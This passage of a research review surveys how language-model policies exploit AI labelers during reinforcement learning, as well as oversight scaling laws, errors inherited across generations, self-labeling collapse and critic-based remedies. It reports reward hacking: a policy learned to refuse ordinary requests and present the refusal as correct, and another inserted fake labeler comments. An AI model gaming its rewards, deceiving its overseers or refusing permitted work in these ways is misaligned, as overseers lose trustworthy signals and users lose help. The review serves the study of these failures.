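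The answers that the policies wrote during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings. These answers were sampled at random, whereas held-out accuracy is measured on the answer a policy gives when it always picks the most probable token. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen labeler, the larger policy's sampled answers were right 23 points more often, but the answers it gave by always picking the most probable token were right only 3.5 points more often, which was within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favored, which a developer might mistake for learning.

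### A control trained on the answer key

Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, using two runs per policy, to test whether the labelers had caused the lack of progress. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the AI labelers' rewards caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which was not clearly different from zero, so the short training recipe may have limited its progress whatever the reward. But the recipe doesn't explain the smaller policy's steep losses in the table. After 150 steps, that policy was still at 32% with the answer key, compared with 9% and 2% with the smallest Qwen2.5 and OLMo labelers.

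Most of the wrongly accepted answers were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen labeler, which had the highest AUC in the study, gave this solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

An AI agent classified 220 of the accepted wrong answers by their first error: a wrong plan in 127, wrong arithmetic in 54, and a misread problem in 28. Wang found no strange symbols or padding, and in most pairings the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. A filter for odd text or excessive length would not have caught them.

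### Labeler quality predicted depth

Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval: −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to exploit better labelers less deeply. The correlation between depth and the labeler's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. In each family with several sizes, policies exploited the larger labeler less deeply. But size predicted depth poorly across families. The three labelers with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

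Wang had also planned two comparisons in advance. In each, the labeler has a larger lead over the policy in the first pairing than in the second. If the capability gap explains the problem, the policy in the first pairing should exploit the labeler no sooner and no more deeply than in the second.

| Comparison | Pairing | Labeler's lead | Steps to a depth of 0.3 | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Depth in steps 101–150 |
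|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B policy, 3B labeler | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B policy, 7B labeler | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B policy, 1.5B labeler | 1.76 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B policy, 3B labeler | 0.99 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened in both comparisons. In the first, the policy reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner against the labeler with the larger lead. This may exaggerate the difference, because exploitation of the 7-billion-parameter labeler flattened out just below 0.5, but the policy was still 2.6 times faster to reach 0.3.

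These comparisons are evidence against a simple version of the gap account, but they don't establish the alternative. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and across all 12 pairings neither AUC nor the labeler's lead clearly predicted how soon exploitation began. Even for depth, the difference between the two correlations was not statistically clear. The pairings also share policies and labelers, so the intervals are too narrow.

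AUC may be a worse guide for labelers trained specially to check answers than for the general chat models Wang used. Wang cites *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which found that in mathematics, policies still exploit labelers that are more accurate, especially fine-tuned ones.

### Why the study can't settle the case of a weaker labeler

A labeler's AUC also depends on whose answers it judges. All four labelers that judged both policies did worse on the larger policy's answers. For example, the AUC of the smallest Qwen2.5 labeler fell from 0.740 to 0.677. A likely reason is that a more capable policy's mistakes are harder to spot. If so, the two accounts partly overlap, because as a policy becomes more capable than its labeler, the labeler's quality would fall on the answers it has to judge.

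Qwen3-0.6B, paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, was the only labeler in the study smaller than its policy. It was not much less capable, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems compared with the policy's 61%. The policy exploited it to a depth of 0.98. The depth with the Qwen2.5 labeler of the policy's own size was 0.97, which left almost no room for a smaller labeler to increase it. Exploitation began no sooner with the smaller labeler, reaching a depth of 0.3 after about 18 steps, compared with 17 for the same-size labeler.

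The smaller labeler also came from a different model family and used a different prompt format, either of which could hide or imitate an effect of the gap. Wang said before the runs that this pairing could not show which account was correct. The first candidate, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, had an AUC of only 0.581, below the minimum of 0.60 that Wang required for training. Testing a truly weaker labeler is therefore difficult at this scale, since a model much less capable than these policies performs close to chance.

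### A small labeler and a trick that worked on larger models

Wang's labelers gave their verdicts without reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labelers with ones that reason before they score. Policies trained with the reasoning labelers gave answers that fooled much stronger models.

As in the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, the scores of one large model were treated as correct. That model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers to open-ended requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then made labelers by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning labelers learned to give a score without reasoning first. The reasoning labelers learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning and then practiced scoring with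 reinforcement learning. Each labeler trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

Policies trained by non-reasoning labelers eventually received nearly the maximum score from their labelers, but the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them rose and then fell. Larger labelers delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the largest did not prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty or giving the labeler rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written.

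When the labelers were reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the trained policies kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read roughly 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter labeler, they found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests and add text presenting the refusal as the correct response. GPT-OSS-120B still gave such answers high scores after the researchers had rewritten its instructions several times to guard against this.

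The trick also worked on a model that had no part in the training. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. These are some of the scores, where "single scores" and "comparisons" describe how the small labeler had judged answers during training:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B policy, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
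| Llama 8B policy, trained on single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The policy trained on comparisons used a related trick and scored almost as high as o3, one of the leading models of 2025. The other two starting models did not reach this level when trained on single scores, and the researchers suspect this is because the starting models differ.

### Why the trick carried over

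Part of the explanation is probably that the small labelers had learned GPT-OSS-120B's way of reasoning, including its weaknesses. When the researchers left out the imitation stage, the trained policies fooled their own labelers but not GPT-OSS-120B. A test on ordinary answers would barely have distinguished labelers trained with the imitation stage from those trained without it. The 4-billion-parameter labeler scored 85.9 with the stage and 85.1 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B. The largest non-reasoning labeler scored higher, at 87.8.

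Imitation doesn't explain why the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, though. A second possibility is that a better labeler rejects crude tricks, so the policy keeps only those that work on many models. Wang's results are weak evidence for this. Answers marked wrong that a policy learned from the weakest Qwen2.5 labeler rarely fooled a Llama model, while those learned from the two stronger labelers sometimes did. The evidence is weak because some of the answers learned from the stronger labelers were actually right.

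Liu and colleagues also varied how much the 8-billion-parameter labeler reasoned, from an average of 43 tokens per verdict to 982. GPT-OSS-120B gave lower final scores when the labeler reasoned less. But because GPT-OSS-120B also gave high scores to useless refusals, the comparison can't show whether longer reasoning leads to better answers.

One consequence of the experiments for developers is that even a much weaker policy can fool a labeler. GPT-4.1 was far more capable than the Llama policy at ordinary tasks, but this lead did not protect it. Neither account of exploitation predicts this if skill is measured only on ordinary answers.

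The second consequence is that an evaluation by another model may miss the problem. Here the score from a separate, stronger model rose fastest once the policy had found the trick, though developers often treat a rise in such a score as evidence that training has worked. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar result on GSM8K for policies that did little reasoning and whose rewards came from a model's own judgments. The share of answers passing the check rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled models from other families with up to 14 billion parameters, and a strict panel drawn from three families still accepted 55% of them.

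Liu and colleagues warn against evaluating with a single model or benchmark, and Zhou's result suggests that adding more models may not be enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a person who read a few dozen answers would have noticed that the policy was no longer doing what users asked. Reading is less likely to catch wrong sums and plausible but false medical claims, because the reader has to check each one.

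### Oversight as a contest between two models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the capability gap into a formula. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and an opponent, usually a more capable model, that tries to defeat it. Each model gets one Elo rating for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill as an opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

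$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

These ratings measure skill at the contest, which can differ from general ability. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. They assume that general ability $g$ makes no difference below some minimum $g_1$, where a model is too weak to play, or above some maximum, where it already plays as well as possible. Between those points, skill at the contest rises in a straight line:

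$$E = E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1)$$

$E_1$ is the rating at the minimum, and the slope $\alpha$ is how many contest points each point of general ability adds. The overseer and opponent roles have separate slopes.

If the two slopes are equal, the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the gap in general ability, as in the gap account. If the opponent's slope is zero, that chance depends only on the overseer, as in the labeler account.

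In debate, the measured slopes were closer to the second case. Two debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer chose the winner without seeing any source text. The researchers tested 13 models on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three datasets, more capable models were better overseers, but they were no better at defeating an overseer when they acted as debaters. On the fourth, general ability made little difference in either role.

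This result probably depends largely on the debate format. A more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent, so the advantage cancels out. In ordinary AI-feedback training, no one argues against the policy, so greater persuasiveness could make it better at misleading the labeler.

### A chain of overseers

If the gap is too wide for one overseer, a developer could try to cross it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the whole gap is $D$ points of general ability, divided into $n$ equal steps. If the overseer has an advantage of $a$ points over an opponent of equal general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

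$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

Shorter steps make each contest easier but add more contests that can go wrong. The formula gives these results for a gap of 800 points:

| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than defeating an overseer of equal ability. Without that advantage, each extra step lowers the chance of success. Even with an advantage of 400 points, the best chain fails two times out of three.

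For debate, the researchers used their measured slopes and starting levels and chose the best number of steps. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for an overseer that picks a side at random. Since the debaters' ratings hardly changed with their general ability, the low success rate is probably due more to a weak first overseer than to a strong final opponent.

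The calculation treats the steps as independent, but the researchers acknowledge that a failure at one step could make later failures more likely. They also prompted their models to compete rather than training them. The formula therefore describes an opponent with fixed skill, while reinforcement learning gives a policy thousands of attempts to find answers that a particular labeler accepts.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

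Wang's largest policy had 1.5 billion parameters and Liu and colleagues' had 8 billion, far fewer than leading models are likely to have. Kenton and colleagues trained a much more capable policy, but they caution that its labeler had similar architecture and training to the policy, and that a much wider gap might produce different kinds of failure. None of these studies paired each of several frontier policies with each of several clearly weaker labelers. If exploitation jumps at some level of ability, as Pan and colleagues observed in other settings, experiments with small policies could miss the jump.

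The studies also used different types of task. Wang could measure accuracy, but only in school mathematics, while Liu and colleagues used open-ended requests scored entirely by other models. A better test would train a strong policy with several labelers that differ in AUC on its answers. All of the labelers would solve far fewer problems than the policy does. The test would also need to remeasure AUC during training, because the policy's later mistakes may be harder to catch than its early ones.

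## What happens when each model labels for the next, or for itself?

If a model's judgments or answers help train its successor, the successor can inherit the model's errors. If a model instead labels its own answers as it trains, it usually improves for a while, but on large sets of problems it tends to end up giving consistent answers instead of correct ones. Researchers have reproduced that collapse many times in small models. The evidence about successive generations is more limited and comes from one documented case at OpenAI and from experiments that stop after two to four rounds.

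These loops run at very different speeds. When each model labels for the next, an error can spread only once per new model, and people can inspect the data in between. In self-labeling, the latest version of the policy usually judges each new batch of answers, so an error can feed back into training hundreds of times in a single run.

### Creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of the models behind ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI linked it to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

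During reinforcement learning, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy style. The researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward tended to favor answers containing those words. This percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was. The reward probably favored those answers because a creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

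OpenAI does not say what kind of model computed the reward. It could have been a language model applying a written principle, a preference model trained on human choices, or something else, so the case is not a confirmed example of AI-feedback training. However, a consistent error in any reward would have much the same effect.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. Rewards led the model to use creature words more often, some of its answers became fine-tuning examples, and training on those examples made the words more common still. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the model overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most of its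 uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool Codex to avoid creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

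OpenAI's account doesn't include a version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples, so it can't show how much of the habit came from them. The habit was also unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for the word "goblin", whereas no single word would reveal the first section's hypothetical preference for confident wording.

### A simple model of inherited error

How far an error builds up over many generations depends on how much of it each generation passes on. The following equation is an illustration, not a finding from any study. If $e_t$ is the error in generation $t$, in percentage points, then

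$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the old error that carries over to the next model, and $b$ is the new error that each round of training adds. If $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $b/(1-a)$. If $a$ is 1 or more, the error grows without limit in the equation, though a real error rate would stop at 100%. The table starts from a model with no error and sets $b$ at 2 percentage points.

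| Inherited fraction $a$ | After 1 generation | After 4 | After 10 | After 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | Never |

After four generations, an error that will settle at 20 points looks much like one that will never settle. An experiment with three or four rounds would need very precise measurements to tell them apart.

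The equation also shows why removing the source of an error may not be enough. Doing so sets $b$ to zero, but the inherited error is only multiplied by $a$ each generation. With $a = 0.9$, more than half of the original error remains after six generations. In these terms, OpenAI lowered $b$ by removing the Nerdy reward and lowered $a$ by filtering the training data.

### Has anyone measured the inherited fraction?

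No experiment has estimated $a$ for a labeler's errors over several generations. The closest evidence comes from *Preference Leakage* (2025), in which Li, Sun and colleagues studied whether a model favors answers from other models trained on data it generated. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two students' answers.

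The researchers measured how much each labeler favored its own student. If $W_{\text{own}}$ is the student's win rate according to the labeler it learned from and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the other labeler, the leakage for that student is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

The score averages this difference over the two students. If each labeler gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other labeler gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. A score of zero means the labelers don't favor their own students.

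Li and colleagues added a generation by having the fine-tuned students write training data for new copies of Mistral. The labelers still favored the new students, although none of them had been trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage on Arena-Hard | Leakage on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeler | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| The labeler's student, using the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
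| The labeler's student, using different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the labeler | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the labeler | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Dividing the averages for the labeler's student by the average for the labeler gives an inherited fraction of 0.82 or 0.94. But the fraction varies widely by benchmark, from 0.62 and 0.64 on Arena-Hard to 1.13 and 1.43 on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the equation above, an error would level off at about 5 points with a fraction of 0.62 and grow without limit with 1.13, so these results don't show whether $a$ is above or below 1. They also cover only one step between generations, and they measure a labeler's favoritism rather than the student's mistakes.

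The students seem to have inherited mainly style and format. The labelers could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini model, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, was close to zero.

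These experiments did not use reinforcement learning. The students imitated written answers, except in one variant, where they learned from human-written examples and then, through DPO, from the labelers' choices between pairs of answers. Leakage in that variant was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. This suggests that a labeler passes on less of its style by judging answers than by writing them, but reinforcement learning over thousands of steps might pass on more than DPO did.

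### New reward models in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used reinforcement learning over four complete rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote new answers, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained the policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million.

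Results were best when each round started from the original fine-tuned model and kept the labels from all earlier rounds. With this setup, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

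Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. The policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A similar run that combined labels the same way but reset the policy improved every round. The carried-over policy gave less varied answers, which probably left fewer good ones for the new reward model to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights helped on average, but the runs that over-optimized most did not recover.

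These experiments show that a policy can carry damage from one round to the next even when its new labels are good. They don't show what happens when the labels also get worse, because the gold model supplied new, correct labels in every round. In a closed loop, the latest policy or a closely related model would supply the labels, and nothing outside the loop would correct its errors.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

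Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that filtering out every example that contains an unwanted habit can fail to stop a student model from inheriting it. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student fine-tuned on the numbers acquired the trait if it shared a base model with the teacher.

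The proposed explanation is that when the two models start from the same weights, imitating any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's own weights moved, so the student also acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect therefore requires the same starting weights, and that this also explains why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it.

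*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes this requirement. It varied the models' starting weights, training text, text order, size and architecture, and found that the teacher and student did not have to match in any of these. Closely related models may still pass on traits more easily. The student may also acquire more than the teacher's trait. In experiments with preferences for 30 colors, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related preferences often increased as well.

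All of these studies train a model to imitate a teacher's output, not by reinforcement learning on the teacher's judgments. They are most relevant to the step in OpenAI's account where a model's answers become fine-tuning data. Deleting every answer that mentions a goblin removes the obvious examples, but the remaining answers may still carry some of the habit.

### A model that scores its own answers

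Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the self-labeling loop widely known with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written answers and on examples of how to score answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The improved model then wrote and scored new answers for another round of training.

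| | After fine-tuning | After one round of self-scoring | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Over the two rounds of self-scoring, the model became slightly better at judging as well as at answering, and its agreement with human rankings rose 3 points. Most of its skill as a labeler came from people, though, since earlier fine-tuning on scoring examples that agreed with human rankings had raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

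The answers grew longer, which makes the win rates harder to interpret, since labelers often favor longer answers. In a small blind comparison, the researchers rated the answers themselves and also favored the later models. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur, and expected the improvement to level off. Gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning, which suggests that training mainly helped the model use what it already knew.

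### Training on the majority answer

On math problems, a policy can label its own answers without reading them. It answers each problem many times, and training treats the most common final answer as correct. Suppose the policy answers the picture-counting problem from the previous section 32 times, giving the wrong total of 31 in 14 answers and the correct total of 41 in only 10. The 14 wrong answers then earn the reward.

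Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. On two sets of competition problems, the model's best scores on new problems matched those from training with the real answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, the model at first improved about as fast as with the real key, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

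The majority reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. When the researchers read the answers, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Repeating one final answer is the easiest way to earn the full reward, because the policy's answers then always match each other.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the majority answer takes over. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer to a problem, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If training continued until the policy had fully adapted to the reward, the new probability would be

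$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's policy, then with $\beta = 1$, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula gives the same result whether or not the majority answer is right.

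He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the majority answer at a geometric rate, provided the majority doesn't change. This rate describes how quickly the policy settles on one answer, and the error on that problem ends at either 0 or 100%, so the rate can't serve as an estimate of $a$ in the earlier equation.

### When does self-labeling collapse?

In reinforcement learning experiments, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with five rewards based on the policy's agreement with itself or its confidence. Every reward helped at first but later did harm. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail. A reward for the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewards for low uncertainty made them repetitive. Tuning the settings changed when training collapsed but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable combination of settings failed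 after about 1,000 steps.

The number of problems mattered more. Over 600 steps, the policy remained stable when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it exploited the reward when it trained on 512 or more. With few problems, the policy probably learns to repeat particular answers and then has little left to learn. With thousands, training keeps rewarding any habit that increases agreement across all of them.

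Even training on wrong majority answers did not always do harm. The researchers chose 32 problems on which the policy's majority answer was almost always wrong. After about 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the policy still improved on other problems. Giving its most common answer more often apparently helped on problems where that answer was already right.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a worse outcome for a small Qwen model trained and tested on the same AIME 2025 competition problems. Nearly all of its majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement among its answers rose toward 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Both results fit the formula, since accuracy on the training problems disappeared in each case. Only the first experiment also tested the policy on other problems.

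Self-labeling is therefore riskiest on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, collapse came much later, but developers have the least need for a new training method on easy problems.

The starting model also affects whether training stays stable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a Qwen model specialized in mathematics remained stable under prolonged training on majority answers, and only on mathematics problems. He, Zuo and colleagues found that a plain 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed within 40 steps and a plain 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model within 200. When a Qwen model of the same size had first been trained on a stronger reasoning model's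 answers, more than 80% of its rewards remained correct throughout.

Researchers still disagree about when the method works. To address this question, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) analyzes the combined update from a whole batch of problems. In its account, the outcome depends on whether the errors from different problems share a component. If they push the policy in unrelated directions, they should largely cancel out, like the random errors in earlier sections. A shared component would accumulate, as in the extreme case of a model that gives the same answer to every problem.

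### Breaking the loop

Collapse could come from the wrong labels or from the policy's ability to change them. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by training on fixed labels, taken from the original model's majority answers. The policy performed about as well as it did with constantly updated labels, and training was much more stable. Yue and Vance also fixed the labels in advance in their successful own-vote experiment. Fixed labels can still reward wrong answers, but the policy can't change them all to match a single stock answer.

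Wrong labels also contribute to collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that obtaining true answers for carefully chosen problems where the majority answer was wrong substantially reduced it. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), other methods filter out uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear, but the reward still depends on the policy's own answers.

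Self-labeling can last longer if the policy checks its work instead of counting votes. He, Zuo and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions take search to find but only arithmetic to check. The policy judged each of its own solutions right or wrong, and those judgments set its rewards. The rewards became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered while the policy's true score kept rising. The result depended on how well the model could follow the request to check. The plain 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two wordings of that request, while a version tuned to follow instructions learned with both.

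## Which remedies have been tested, and how well do they work?

No tested remedy fully stops a policy from exploiting its labeler, but several weaken or delay the exploitation. The most dependable ones give the labeler something true to check against, such as a reference answer, but developers often don't have one. Without one, the best-supported option is to train a critic that argues against each answer before the labeler judges it. In the largest experiment with this method, the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on an AI labeler's verdicts and training on an answer key. Developers can also limit how much training changes the policy, or retrain the labeler on the policy's newer answers, but both methods work well only if some information comes from outside the labeler.

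### Training a policy against a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The labeler, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in one comparison run.

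Their method builds on debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two models argue before a weaker judge. The hope is that a judge who can't assess a whole solution can still settle a dispute about one step in it.

The same policy plays two roles, solver and critic. As the solver, it reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer. As the critic, it sees the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. The labeler reads all three texts and votes on whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the solver's reward, $r$, is the share of votes for the solver. The critic receives $1-r$. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. About half of each training batch updates the policy as solver and half as critic. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer.

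In the baseline, the labeler judged each solution without a critique. To track its reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the labeler's verdicts and the truth. If $b$ is the share of the policy's answers that are right, $q$ the share that the labeler accepts, and $J$ Youden's index (its acceptance rate for right answers minus its rate for wrong ones), then

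$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts carry no information. If a policy answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly, and the labeler accepts 480 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.50. If the policy then learns to sound more convincing without answering more problems correctly, the labeler might accept 570 right answers and 320 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.89, while the MCC would fall to about 0.23.

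The baseline's reward kept rising as the MCC fell, and its accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Labeler with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

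The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first row and the last, or about 45%. The ceiling comes from a single run, so this percentage is uncertain. The researchers put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The more stable accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the baseline has peaked and would probably train past that point. The stopping point matters much less with the critic.

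### What the policy learned without a critic

The baseline policy learned to insert comments written as if they came from the labeler or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the labeler's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with the critic did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

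The ability to fool the labeler carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap between training and held-out reward widened sharply for the policy trained on the answer key but only slightly for the baseline. One explanation is that the labeler makes much the same exploitable errors on every problem, while the mathematics varies. If so, a few prompts on which the labeler is easy to fool could affect the policy's answers to many others.

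### The critic also exploits the labeler

The critic's reward comes from the same labeler, so the critic can also increase its reward by misleading the labeler. In early experiments without a word limit, the labeler favored long critiques, so critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. According to a separate post by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results.

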